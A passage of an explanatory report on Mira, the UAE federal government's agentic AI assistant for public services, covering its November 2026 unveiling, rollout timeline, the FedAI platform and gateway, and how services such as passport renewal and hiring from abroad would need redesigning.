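# Mira, the UAE's AI assistant for government services

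## What the UAE announced and what came before it

Mira is an AI assistant that the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to put on people's phones. Users will tell it in ordinary language which government service they need, and it will carry out the transaction. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, unveiled Mira on 23 November 2026. The government plans to open the first services to the public in March 2027 and the rest by the end of that year.

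Almost everything known about Mira comes from the government or from UAE news outlets covering government events, so for now, descriptions of what it does reflect what officials intend it to do.

### The launch on 23 November

The event took place at the Dubai Exhibition Centre, according to a photo caption in The National's editorial *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026). Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) gives the venue as Expo City Dubai, where the centre is located. About 1,000 federal officials attended. The government calls the assistant its "concierge agent" in English.

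Sheikh Mohammed made the broadest promise, in a post on X whose full text appears in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد الشكل الجديد لخدمات حكومة الإمارات* (2026). He described a single interface for all government services, on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. He wrote that Mira would answer questions about government transactions and carry them out. He said it would coordinate with the government bodies involved, identify the customer, supply the customer's official documents and work around the clock. His examples were a parent asking how a child is doing at a public school, a patient tracking appointments and speaking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a retiree asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card.

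These examples differ a lot in difficulty. To answer the parent or the retiree, the assistant has to find and read the right record, but to renew a passport it has to change a record with a government authority's approval.

Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, runs the wider AI programme to which Mira belongs. Al Bayan quoted him as saying that users will not need to search for a service or know its procedures, because explaining what they need will be enough to start the transaction. He also called Mira the first government assistant designed to work for all citizens and residents, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) in Gulf News.

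Saseendran reports that Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister in Gergawi's department, said people would no longer have to remember which body provides a service or what each one requires. Mira will use information that government bodies already hold to prepare the necessary documents and present them on the customer's behalf. Users will be able to write or speak in their own language. Bin Taliah also said that a priority group of services will be available from March 2027, with others added in phases.

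Al Bayan reports that Mira will help the user find the right service, review the data, confirm the request and complete the transaction, roughly in that order and following the requirements of each service. The confirmation step suggests that somebody checks the request before it goes through, but Al Bayan does not say whether that is always the user.

### An assistant that acts

Officials describe the technology behind Mira as agentic AI, which means AI that plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal, as well as answering questions. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* similarly defines an AI agent as a system that can make decisions and pursue specific goals with limited supervision. The government's Arabic term for agentic AI translates more literally as "assisting AI".

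Passport renewal shows the difference. Suppose a citizen types that her passport expires in May and she has a trip in June. An assistant that only informs will reply with the required documents, the fee and a link to the application form. She then opens the form, signs in, enters her details, uploads a photograph and pays. If the assistant gave her an outdated fee, she will probably find out on the payment page.

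An agentic assistant given the same message would try to complete the renewal. It would have to establish who she is, look up her current passport, check whether she qualifies for a renewal, collect the documents the government already has, fill in the application, ask her to approve it and pay, submit it to the passport authority, and tell her when the new passport is ready. These steps are illustrative because the government has not published Mira's own, but any assistant that renews passports needs a similar sequence. Each step can fail separately. For example, the assistant might find the wrong record or submit an application the user had not meant to make.

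When an assistant only provides information, a mistaken answer has no official consequence until the user acts on it, so she has a chance to catch the mistake first. An agentic assistant is more convenient because it does much of the user's work, but this also gives her fewer chances to spot a mistake.

### From the April target to the end of 2027

Mira is one product of a larger programme. On 23 April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed wrote at the time that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National reported, and promised to train every federal employee to use it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the work, and Gergawi leads the task force carrying it out. Ministries and federal departments were to adopt the agents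 in phases, with performance assessments along the way.

The main dates since then, and those still to come, are these:

- 23 April 2026: the Cabinet sets the two-year target.
- 10 June 2026: more than 50 ministries and other federal entities take part in a workshop on applying agentic AI, according to Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة عمل حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: Emarat Al Youm's *100 مسؤول في ورشة «مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي»* (2026) reports a further workshop, where more than 100 officials worked on one of the programme's main tracks. The 50 per cent target stands.
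- October 2026: Sheikh Mohammed outlines a new direction for government services, which Gergawi later described as the step that led to Mira.
- 23 November 2026: Sheikh Mohammed unveils Mira.
- 30 November 2026: the government reports a workshop to speed up the readiness of government entities for Mira, with Gergawi present, in Al Bayan's *ورشة عمل لتسريع جاهزية الجهات الحكومية لـ«ميره»* (2026).
- 8 December 2026: Ata (2026), in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*, reports the opening of Mira Lab, where visitors to the GITEX technology fair can try services from 27 federal entities.
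- March 2027: the priority services open to the public.
- End of 2027: all government services are available through Mira.
- April 2028: the two years that the Cabinet announced in April 2026 run out.

After a government retreat in Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Mohammed had also announced a first wave of government AI agents. According to Fast Company Middle East, those agents work on tax auditing, procurement, technical support and "customer happiness", the UAE's term for customer service. Three of the four are largely back-office jobs, where an official can check the output before it affects the public, whereas Mira will deal with the public directly.

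The schedule is tight, with 14 weeks between the unveiling and the start of March. Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) reported that the government kept to the March date after the readiness workshop. After the March opening, federal entities have ten months to add everything else. Bin Taliah said the first services were chosen for their importance to citizens and residents. These services may not be easy to automate, so the March opening could be one of the harder parts of the rollout.

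### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on March 2027 but vary on what will open then. Bin Taliah named residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The news site 24.ae's *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة".. مساعداً حكومياً بالذكاء الاصطناعي ينجز المعاملات بالمحادثة* (2026) lists the same five areas. Al Bayan reported only that "a number of" services would be ready in the first phase. Sheikh Mohammed's examples include pensions and investors' contracts, which are on neither list. The simplest explanation is that he was describing the finished product and bin Taliah was describing the first phase.

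Even the list of five is vague, because "education" and "healthcare" are areas of government that each contain many services. Showing a parent a school report and transferring a child to a different school would both count as education services. Only passport renewal is specific enough for a reader to know what will work in March.

Sheikh Mohammed's post includes visitors, but Gergawi spoke of citizens and residents, and bin Taliah described the first services as important to those same two groups. A tourist would have little use for UAE passport renewal or residency services. It seems likely that the government wants to serve visitors eventually but has not said when.

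The biggest ambiguity is what "all" covers. Saseendran reported the aim as making all UAE government services available by the end of 2027, and 24.ae wrote of "all government services". The UAE has two levels of government, and the evidence points to the federal level only, though a resident could easily take the phrase to include renewing a car's registration or paying an electricity bill. The officials at the launch were federal, the April plan covered ministries and federal departments, and "the UAE Government" normally means the federal government in both Arabic and English. On this reading, Mira will cover every federal service but may leave out many of the services that people use most often.

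### Two levels of government

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the largest. Broadly, the federal government handles matters that have to be uniform across the country, such as nationality, passports and identity cards. Each emirate also has its own government, which handles local matters such as roads and municipal services.

The emirates have built their own digital services. Abu Dhabi has an app called TAMM, and Dubai has DubaiNow. According to the UAE Government's *Service channels*, DubaiNow includes a platform for Emirati citizens that covers housing grants, social benefits, electricity and water. Dubai's transport authority, RTA, launched a chatbot called Mahboub in October 2018. It now offers 330 services in Arabic and English, and customers can use it to renew a vehicle's registration, pay a fine or book an appointment.

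Mahboub, the chatbot of one authority in one emirate, already handles government transactions in the UAE. Gergawi's claim to a first covered only an assistant for all citizens and residents. Mira is new in its breadth, since it has to work across many federal bodies with different rules and computer systems, while a single authority can build a chatbot around services it controls.

For users, the two levels already overlap somewhat. The UAE Government describes a benefits page that people can reach through TAMM, an Abu Dhabi app, with services in healthcare, housing, pensions, passports and identity cards. The app therefore already leads to some of the services Mira is meant to offer. If Mira stays federal, a resident of Dubai or Abu Dhabi will still need to use at least two assistants and know which government does what, something Bin Taliah promised to spare people.

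### From counters to chat

At the launch, Gergawi presented Mira as the latest stage of a long effort. Government services began in the 1970s, he said, and developed through the 1980s and 1990s. For much of that time, using a service meant visiting an office. Saseendran reported that Sheikh Mohammed used to visit service centres himself to look for obstacles between customers and staff, and once ordered the doors between them removed.

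The government also put pressure on its offices by inspecting them without warning, publishing rankings of the best and worst departments, and paying bonuses to staff who raised standards, according to an opinion article in The National (2025). The same article credits the Emirates ID, a card that links its holder to different services, and UAE Pass, the national digital identity, with making it much easier to move services away from the counter. Offices that could identify people online had less need to see them in person. Services moved first to websites, and then many federal and local bodies launched phone apps.

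The apps let people avoid the queue, but people had to know which of many apps to open. The federal government first addressed this problem with U-Ask, an AI chatbot on its official website. Dubai Eye's *UAE launches AI-powered chatbot platform 'U-Ask'* reported that, at its launch, U-Ask told users the requirements for a service and gave them a direct link to the application. Bin Taliah, then the government's head of services, introduced that chatbot too. Khaleej Times reported that he described it as a round-the-clock information and support service.

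U-Ask has since grown. According to a UAE Government description dated 17 July 2026, it uses large language models, the technology behind most current chatbots, to work out what a user wants. It communicates in Arabic and English and can translate its answers into more than 30 languages. People can use it by text, voice and video, which the government says helps older users and people with disabilities. It also connects to UAE Pass and other government systems.

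It is unclear whether U-Ask can complete transactions itself. The government writes that users get answers and are then "guided to relevant services". It also writes that U-Ask helps people "complete government transactions more easily", which could mean either supplying the right link or submitting the form. Sheikh Mohammed's emphasis on Mira carrying out transactions, not just answering questions about them, suggests that the government sees U-Ask mainly as a source of answers. The safest conclusion is that U-Ask can explain a federal service and direct the user to it, but the user generally still has to apply.

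There is little public evidence of how well U-Ask works. The UAE Government says digital initiatives "such as U-Ask" contributed to an estimated 11 million fewer visits to service centres, but that figure covers an unknown number of other projects, which could include ordinary apps. It also does not measure how often U-Ask answers correctly, which would have been a useful starting point for predicting how Mira will perform.

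### What officials have left out

Sheikh Mohammed's post gives no technical or financial details, such as the AI model underneath Mira, the companies supplying it, the cost, or any independent test. In their reported remarks, Gergawi and bin Taliah concentrated on what users will be able to do.

The software company iFynx's *UAE Mira vs Saudi AI Assistant* (2026) puts the number of partners that have joined FedAI, the shared platform on which federal entities are to build and run their AI agents, at 17. Mira's suppliers may be among them, but a company could be a partner without supplying any part of Mira. The government was more open about who developed U-Ask. Dubai Eye named Microsoft and the consulting firm PwC Middle East as its developers when it launched.

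The missing test results matter most to users. Someone deciding in March whether to let Mira renew a residency permit will want to know how often it gets renewals right and who outside the government has checked. The choice of model affects how well Mira handles different languages and long tasks, and the cost will help taxpayers judge whether the project was worth it.

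## Putting all federal services behind one assistant

On 25 November 2026, two days after the unveiling, Sheikh Mohammed chaired a Cabinet meeting that reviewed the rollout plan for Mira. He instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira by deadlines the Cabinet had approved, and called for executive teams to speed up the work. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) carries the English text from WAM, the state news agency.

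Without an order like this, an entity with its own popular app would have little reason to spend staff time connecting to somebody else's assistant. But outsiders can't easily check whether entities are obeying the order, because the government does not appear to have published the deadlines for individual entities, the members of the executive teams, or what happens to an entity that connects late.

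### Will existing apps and service centres close?

Some Arabic reports made a stronger claim than the English ones. The newspaper Al Ittihad and Sky News Arabia both ran headlines saying the Cabinet had approved Mira as the "unified and exclusive platform" for UAE government services. The headlines match almost word for word, so they probably come from the same official text and should count as one piece of evidence. Taken literally, "exclusive" would mean that people could no longer get a federal service any other way, and that existing apps, websites and service centres would close.

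In his post about the meeting, as quoted by Al Bayan, Sheikh Mohammed promised "one interface for all government services" and told federal entities to connect to it, but he did not mention closing other platforms. Al Bayan adds that people will be able to complete transactions without moving between platforms, which would be true even if the others stayed open.

The existing channels are also too busy to close quickly. According to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل مع بداية الموسم* (2026), government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025 through 1,633 digital services, and people downloaded government apps 15.8 million times. Mira will open in March with only a priority group of services. Customers will need the current app or counter for other services until the responsible entities connect them to Mira.

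No official has announced that existing channels will close, and most will almost certainly stay open until late 2027. Their future after that is unknown. "Exclusive" could have a weaker meaning, for example that federal entities may not launch rival assistants, which would fit the goal of a single interface without requiring service counters to close. However, the government has not promised to keep the counters, and closing them would most hurt people who cannot comfortably use an assistant on a phone.

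### Who runs the programme

Gergawi chairs the executive committee of the agentic AI programme, under Sheikh Mansour's oversight. Its work is divided into tracks. According to Zawya, Bin Taliah leads the track for services, and Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the Cabinet, leads the one for operations and institutional support. The operations track covers internal work such as human resources, procurement and audit. An AI and data track launched the shared technology, and a strategic track began in August with a workshop that Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) describes.

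Each federal entity also has its own team. Under a framework the Cabinet adopted on 18 May, the entity's minister or head leads the team, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The other members are the entity's leaders for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. This makes it difficult for a minister to leave the project to the IT department. The teams also set targets and choose the indicators for judging the change, which gives them some room to pick targets they can meet.

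### From April to November

The May meeting also approved a list of federal services for the programme's first phase, in four categories: citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It began a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Nine technology companies joined the training in November, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

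The government then launched its first four AI agents at an Abu Dhabi retreat attended by more than 400 ministers and officials. Even the customer happiness agent, the one closest to the public, is a staff tool that finds information for employees who answer customers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Those employees can notice a strange answer before passing it on. The next AI system the Cabinet announced, an "AI adviser" of 32 agents that it began using in September, also serves officials by analysing policies and laws for ministers, Al Bayan reports. These projects may have taught the government a lot about building agents, but they provide little evidence of how an agent will perform when only a member of the public is checking it.

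More than 300 people from 50 federal entities attended the June workshop. Each entity had to choose one service or operation and launch an agentic version of it within 90 days. Zawya lists three phases: exploring the options and choosing one, designing how the new version should work, and planning the implementation. The last phase produces a list of requirements and "initial execution plans" rather than a working service, so an entity that reports finishing a 90-day cycle could have either a service that people are using or only a plan for one.

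Participants discussed two tests for choosing what to convert. One was how much a change would matter, based on how many transactions the entity handles each year and how many people they affect. The other was how ready the work was, based on whether the entity has written clear procedures, keeps its data up to date and has already automated some steps. A service can do well on one test and badly on the other. Residence permits, for example, affect many people but may involve more exceptions than a rarely used certificate. An entity with a 90-day deadline and a minister monitoring its progress therefore has a reason to choose the certificate.

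The first cycle should have ended in early September. The government does not appear to have reported how many entities finished or which services they chose. Sheikh Mohammed said in September that the government's annual meetings, planned for 8 to 10 November, would review each entity's progress with agentic AI. If the government published that review, outsiders could see which entities are likely to be ready for March. On 30 November, Gergawi was still running a workshop on readiness. Al Bayan quotes him as saying that the government was moving from developing services to completely redesigning the experience of using them. The government has already issued a design guide for that work.

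### FedAI and the National AI Gateway

The Cabinet approved FedAI, the shared platform for entities' AI agents, at the same meeting where it ordered the entities to connect to Mira. Without a shared platform, 50 entities might each choose a model, negotiate a contract, arrange secure computers and write similar software. FedAI could let one ministry build a tool that reads uploaded certificates and the others reuse it. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government expects such sharing to reduce development costs and speed up new services. However, a tool that misreads certificates at one ministry will also misread them at every other ministry that has adopted it.

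Entities will reach FedAI through the National AI Gateway. In the software industry, an AI gateway usually means a checkpoint between an organisation's programs and the AI models they use. A ministry's program sends its request to the gateway, which checks that the program has permission, passes the request to a suitable model, keeps a record and returns the answer. This lets a ministry change models without rewriting its program, and lets the government cut off a faulty model everywhere at once.

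Al Bayan describes the gateway as closer to a catalogue, which entities will use to look through approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and the technical requirements for connecting. In Gulf News, WAM calls it "a single secure point of access", which could describe a catalogue or a checkpoint, and it may well be both. The difference would matter to Mira's users during an outage. If all of Mira's requests pass through the gateway, Mira stops working whenever the gateway does, whereas people outside government might not notice if a catalogue went offline.

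Officials call FedAI "sovereign". In Al Bayan's account, the word most clearly applies to its use of open models, AI models that anyone can download and run. FedAI will host these in an environment under state control, so a ministry's questions and files do not have to leave it. Al Bayan presents this as a governed alternative to officials using whatever tools they find online. An employee who pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot sends it to a company that may have no contract with the ministry.

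Closed models are harder to make sovereign, because their developers usually keep the model files and sell access through a cloud service. Many of FedAI's 17 partners are foreign sellers of cloud services or AI. Al Bayan lists Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM from the United States and Cohere from Canada, along with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, the telecoms operators Etisalat and du, and Inception42, Presight, Core42, Moro Hub, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC. The state could keep its data on machines in the UAE and still depend on a foreign company to run or update the software. The strategy also requires only 90 per cent of agentic AI systems to run on secure government infrastructure, so some could run elsewhere.

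It is not certain that Mira will run on FedAI, though it would be odd for the government to build a national platform for AI agents and then run its best-known agent somewhere else. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reports that the platform "is expected to support Mira" but does not attribute this to a named official. Officials also have not said what each partner will supply, who will operate the gateway, or whether closed foreign models will run inside the country.

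### Three ways to organise the services

An order to connect services to Mira could lead to quite different systems. In one design, a single assistant applies the rules for every service and works directly in each entity's computer systems. In another, a front assistant talks to the user, identifies the responsible entity and passes the request to an agent run by that entity. The older alternative is to keep separate apps and let people find the right one. The table compares the three designs in general terms because no test of Mira has been published.

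| | One assistant does everything | One assistant passes requests to entities' agents | Separate apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | One conversation, with fairly even quality | One conversation, with quality that varies by entity | People must find and learn each app |
| Cost | One system to build, but a central team must track every entity's rules | A front assistant and many agents, which can share parts | Each entity pays for a whole app |
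| Accountability | Hard to tell the central team's mistakes from the entity's | Clear only if records show which agent went wrong | The entity is responsible |
| Outages | One fault can stop every service | An agent's fault stops one entity's services, and a fault at the front stops them all | One fault stops one entity's services |

Mira will probably use the middle design. FedAI exists so that federal entities can build their own agents, entities were each asked to convert their own work during the 90-day cycles, and Al Ittihad reports that Mira will complete transactions according to each service's requirements. This would make little sense if a central team planned to rebuild 1,633 services itself. But "connect" could also mean that Mira will operate an entity's existing system directly, and the government may do this for simple services and use agents for complicated ones.

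The main advantage of the middle design is that the people who know a rule also maintain the software that applies it. If the identity authority changes the conditions for a residence permit, its own staff can update its agent the same day. A central team would first have to hear about the change, understand it and schedule it alongside changes from dozens of other entities.

The drawback is that a request can go wrong as it passes from one agent to another. If a resident asks Mira to renew a permit and the front assistant mistakenly sends the identity authority's agent a cancellation request, that agent will cancel the permit as instructed. The resident would see one mistake by Mira, but the team behind the front assistant and the authority could each argue that the other should have caught it. With a separate app, the resident would know whom to complain to. To settle the dispute, somebody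 needs a record of what the resident typed, what the front assistant passed on and what the authority's agent did.

Outages are the strongest argument against relying on one interface, because every extra system a request depends on adds to the downtime. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a request to Mira needs the front assistant, the gateway, the sign-in system and the entity's own system, and that each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If their faults are independent, all four work together about 99.6 per cent of the time (0.999⁴), so requests would fail for roughly 35 hours a year. An ordinary app that needs only the last two would fail for about 17.5 hours.

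A fault would also affect many more people. When one ministry's app fails today, people can still use the others. Government bodies handled about 35,000 digital transactions in an average hour last year. If all of them went through Mira, an hour-long fault in the front assistant would interrupt roughly that many.

These points support making Mira the main way to reach federal services, but not the only one. People who do not know which ministry they need would benefit most from it, while people who already have an app that works could keep using it, especially when Mira is down. Keeping both costs more because each entity would have to maintain its app as well as its agent, and the two could show different information, such as different fees. Entities might also neglect Mira if they can fall back on a familiar system, which may be why the Cabinet set deadlines. But closing the old channels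 would remove the backup, so it would be unwise to do that before Mira has run reliably for a year or two.

### What a federal assistant may leave out

Abu Dhabi and Dubai are each building a single interface for the local services that a federal Mira would not cover. Abu Dhabi's app, TAMM, covers more than 1,100 public and private services, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2025). Residents can use it to buy and sell vehicles, complete property transactions and access Abu Dhabi Police services. Its AutoGov feature handles recurring tasks such as renewing licences, paying bills and booking healthcare appointments. Officials want Mira to handle this kind of errand, but many of these tasks are the emirate's responsibility.

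TAMM is also relevant to the question of closures, because Abu Dhabi evidently still expects some people to want help from a person. The emirate wants to become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, but the same upgrade that introduced AutoGov added mobile help centres, where live employees appear as holograms and guide customers through a service in Arabic or English.

Dubai is also bringing its services together. On 1 April 2026 Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince, gave all Dubai government entities one year to combine their services for individuals and businesses in a unified digital system. The deadline falls about a month after Mira is due to open. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities to integrate all individual, business* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "reduce the number of platforms". That wording suggests some existing platforms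 will close, which no federal official has said about Mira. Sheikh Hamdan also reviewed an AI agent that lets people request and complete Dubai government services by chat, so Dubai may soon have its own version of Mira.

Someone in Abu Dhabi who buys a used car and renews a passport in the same month would use TAMM for the car and Mira for the passport. If the two levels of government connected their assistants, people could use one for both. TAMM already has a partnership with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs to attest documents digitally, so a local app can offer a federal service. Mira could pass car questions to TAMM much as it would pass passport questions to the passport authority. The politics also look manageable, at least in Dubai, where Sheikh Hamdan is also a federal deputy prime minister and attended the launch of FedAI's partners. So far, neither the federal government nor the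 emirates have announced such a link, and the Cabinet's order to connect applies only to federal entities.

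## Redesigning a service so that Mira can complete it

The government wants federal entities to redesign their services before connecting them to Mira, and in August 2026 it issued a guide on how to do it. An entity could comply with the Cabinet's order by connecting Mira to its existing forms, but Mira would then fill in the same fields and upload the same documents that customers do now, including unnecessary ones.

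### The August design guide

The National Committee for Agentic AI launched the guide at a workshop for service and AI teams from federal entities. The UAE Government (2026) offers the guide only in Arabic, with a short English summary. At the workshop, Bin Taliah argued, as he later did for Mira, that the government, not the customer, should do the work of getting a request through. Al Bayan reports that he proposed judging an assistant by whether it gets customers what they want, not by how many messages it exchanges with them.

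The table lists the guide's main principles, roughly in Al Bayan's order, and what an entity would need to have ready for each. The second column is an inference, because the public summaries are more about what customers should experience than about what entities must build.

| Principle | What the entity needs |
|---|---|
| Understand the need | A list of the service's variants and the questions that tell them apart |
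| Reuse data the government holds | A note of which database holds each item, and a connection to it |
| Show the steps | One up-to-date list of steps, documents, fees and waiting times |
| Obtain consent | A plain summary of what will change if the user agrees |
| Act through government systems | Eligibility rules that software can check, and a connection that can submit requests |
| Follow up | A status record showing the current stage and who must act next |
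| Take payment | A fee table and a rule for refunds |
| Deliver a result | A definition of "finished", and a named official who answers for the service |

The eligibility rules will probably take the most work. An employee at a counter can apply a vague rule by using common sense or asking a colleague, but software needs a condition it can check against a record. It can check whether a passport has expired or has less than 12 months left, because a database holds the expiry date. Before it can check whether a photo is recent, somebody has to decide how many months count as recent. If an AI model decided case by case, it might treat two identical applicants differently.

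Connections to government systems are another likely bottleneck. U-Ask already links to these systems through APIs, according to the UAE Government's *U-Ask*. APIs are standard ways for one program to request data or actions from another. Some entities may be able to build on those links, but a link that lets a program look up a permit may not let it submit a permit application.

Much of the August guide draws on ideas from earlier policy. An older federal document on principles and standards for designing government services already limited digital services to three steps, including payment. It also said people should not have to give government the same information twice, which is known as the once-only principle. In April the Cabinet added a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data, according to Dubai Media Office. The new element is that software will carry out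 the steps for the customer.

The older standards also require entities to plan an equally easy route for people who cannot use digital channels or prefer not to. If that rule still applies, closing every service counter would break it.

### Renewing a passport

Passport renewal should be among the easiest services to redesign. It has one applicant, and a single federal body, the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP), sets the rules.

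"I need a new passport" can mean several things. ICP lists separate services for a first passport, a renewal, a replacement for a damaged passport, and a replacement because the pages are full or the holder's details have changed. A citizen whose passport has three years left but no blank pages needs a replacement. Her record will show the expiry date but probably not that the pages are full, so Mira would have to ask her why she wants a new passport.

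Mira then has to check whether the citizen qualifies, but official sources give different limits. ICP has accepted renewals in the last year of a passport's validity since 18 August 2025, according to Aletihad's *ICP permits passport renewal up to one year before expiry*. The UAE Government's *Documents needed to apply for a passport* still gives a limit of six months. An assistant relying on that page would turn away a citizen with eight months left, even though she can renew.

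The lists of documents differ too. Ajman Government's *Passport Renewal* lists the original family record, Emirates ID and old passport, along with recent photos. According to the UAE Government, ICP shows the applicant a recent photo if it has one on file and lets her use it or submit another. Ajman's list may be out of date.

Even the required photo size is unclear. The UAE Government specifies 5.5 by 4.5 centimetres, then gives the width as 35 to 40 millimetres. No photo can meet both rules, unless the smaller figure refers to something else, such as the face. A clerk would know which photos ICP accepts, but software that checks uploads needs one exact size. Before connecting the service, its owner should settle these conflicts and publish a single list for Mira and every government website.

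Once the data is in place, Mira could show the citizen the photo, the delivery address, the fee and the expected date, and ask her to approve them. The guide calls for consent before any action. If an entity applied this to every database lookup, the citizen could face a string of confirmations. For a renewal, one approval covering the whole plan and the payment seems enough.

Pakistan Observer puts the cost at 65 dirhams (about $18): 10 for the request, 40 for issuing the passport and 15 for delivery. Economy Middle East gives the same total for citizens renewing from abroad. The guide lists payment near the end, but under Ajman's procedure applicants pay when they apply, so Mira would need to collect the fee before submitting the request. ICP issues the passport 48 hours after accepting a valid request, according to Pakistan Observer. During that time Mira should be able to tell the citizen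 whether ICP has accepted the request, printed the passport or sent it.

An ordinary passport renewal does not require a visit. The main exception is likely to be an applicant over 15 whose fingerprints and signature are not on file. The UAE Government also directs unspecified "special cases" to service centres. Dubai's immigration directorate, GDRFA Dubai, also renews passports through its centres and app, according to its *UAE Citizen’s passport renewal service*. ICP and the directorate would need to agree which of them handles a Dubai citizen's request and which official fixes it if it goes wrong.

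Despite this preparation, Mira can save passport applicants only a little time. ICP advertises that people can already complete services on its app within minutes, and Gulf News' *UAE citizens can now renew passports in five minutes* describes a counter at Abu Dhabi's airport where renewal takes less than five minutes. Adults also need to renew only about once a decade. Passport renewal is a good test of whether Mira works, but larger time savings will have to come from services that people find harder.

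### Hiring someone from abroad

Suppose a company in Sharjah wants to hire an accountant who lives in Jordan. The company needs a work permit for her from the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE), which also handles employment contracts. She needs an entry permit from ICP to enter the country and complete the procedures for residence.

The employer starts the request, so Mira first has to confirm that the user is authorized to act for the company. It also has to find out whether the worker is abroad, already employed in the UAE or living there with family, because this affects which permit the worker needs.

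Government records help less here than they do with a passport. An emirate's government normally issues a company's trade licence, so Mira would need a connection outside the federal network to check it. If the accountant has never dealt with the UAE, no government database there holds her passport or degree. City Pearl's *Emirates ID Services*, a guide on a private website, lists a photo, passport and entry permit as requirements for a first Emirates ID. Under the once-only principle, ICP should not ask the accountant for her passport if the employer has already given it to MOHRE.

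The accountant and the company also have to consent separately. The company might enter a lower salary than the one it promised the accountant, so its approval cannot count as hers. Mira should show her the terms in a language she reads, and the application should go ahead only after she has signed.

MOHRE and ICP then make separate decisions. If MOHRE approves the job and ICP refuses entry, the company will have permission to employ someone who cannot come. A shared status record would let both parties see this. With separate records, the company might see "completed" while the accountant was still waiting in Amman.

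Payment is also harder, because MOHRE's charges depend on how it classifies the employer, so Mira cannot quote a price until it has looked up the company. It must also send the bill to the company, because UAE labour law bars employers from charging workers for recruitment. Under the older standards, customers should be able to pay all the fees in a bundle at once. If a later stage then fails, part of the money must be refunded. ICP already has a service for refunding issuance fees when a transaction is not completed, but a joint bundle would need a refund rule that covers both authorities.

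Mira cannot eliminate all of the accountant's visits. The older standards cite the medical test as an example of a step that must be done in person, and City Pearl lists fingerprinting as compulsory from the age of 15. An assistant could still help by booking both appointments for the same morning.

Officials may have to decide some cases themselves, such as when the software cannot verify a degree. Noqta (2026) gives the wider programme's principle as "human leads, AI enables", but this does not specify which MOHRE applications need a human decision. The ministry would have to list those applications before Mira starts sending it requests.

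The process also continues after MOHRE approves the work permit. The company wants an accountant who can start work, and the accountant wants the legal right to live in the UAE. If Bin Taliah's standard applies, Mira should not report success until the accountant has her residence permit and identity card.

### Removing steps before automating them

ICP has already simplified several services without an AI agent. By May 2024, it had cut its passport, identity card and residence permit applications from four steps to one, according to Khaleej Times. It removed four of the ten fields in passport applications and filled in the rest from its records. The Law Reporters' *The ICP initiative aligns with the UAE’s Zero Government Bureaucracy programme* adds that ICP stopped requiring a photo attachment for passports and began retrieving residents' health insurance documents through a direct link.

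Some citizens no longer have to apply to ICP to renew their passports and identity cards. Under its Taqdeer package for older people and people with disabilities who receive social support, ICP monitors the expiry dates, renews the documents and delivers them to the holders' homes. Beneficiaries do not have to do anything, according to Gulf News' *UAE launches automatic passport and Emirates ID renewals*. In August, ICP opened a public consultation on how to improve the package (*Consultation on customers satisfaction with Taqdeer Package*, 2026).

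An automatic service like this leaves an assistant with almost nothing to do. It also fits poorly with the August guide, which calls for the customer's consent before any action. Most people will welcome a renewed passport, but some might have moved house or want a different photo. If ICP extended the scheme to all citizens, it could message each of them before their passport expires, showing the photo, address and fee, and renew it when they reply yes. This would get their consent without requiring an application.

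Removing an unnecessary step saves more than automating it, because an automated step still needs software and still goes wrong sometimes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that ICP staff spend three minutes checking the photo in each of 100,000 applications, or 5,000 hours a year. Software then handles 95 per cent of the photos and sends staff the 5,000 difficult ones, which take six minutes each. Staff still spend 500 hours a year on photos, and ICP has to pay for the software. If ICP can safely use the photos it already holds, it saves all 5,000 hours, and no applicant has to wait for staff to check a photo.

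A redesign can also combine two services. ICP now lets citizens renew their passport and Emirates ID in a single transaction, according to Emirates 24/7's *ICP Implements 15 Zero Bureaucracy Service Projects* (2026). Aletihad's *ICP enables UAE Nationals to renew Emirates ID cards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ICP extended the renewal period for citizens' identity cards from six months before expiry to a year, the same as for passports. This made the combined renewal more useful, because a citizen with nine months left on both documents could previously renew only the passport.

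Automation is more useful where the government cannot get the information any other way. ICP sees opportunities to work with Google on document verification. Document verification software could help with the accountant's Jordanian degree, but using it on an uploaded copy of a UAE passport would be wasteful because ICP issued the original and can look it up.

Some inconvenient steps should stay. The accountant's signature protects her from a contract she has not agreed to, and the medical test serves a public health purpose. Other steps may survive only because an old regulation requires them. Under the older standards, entities should identify the laws and regulations that prevent a fully digital service and look for solutions. Changing a regulation can take longer than writing software, so an entity with a deadline in March may be tempted to automate its existing procedure instead.

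### Which services should go first

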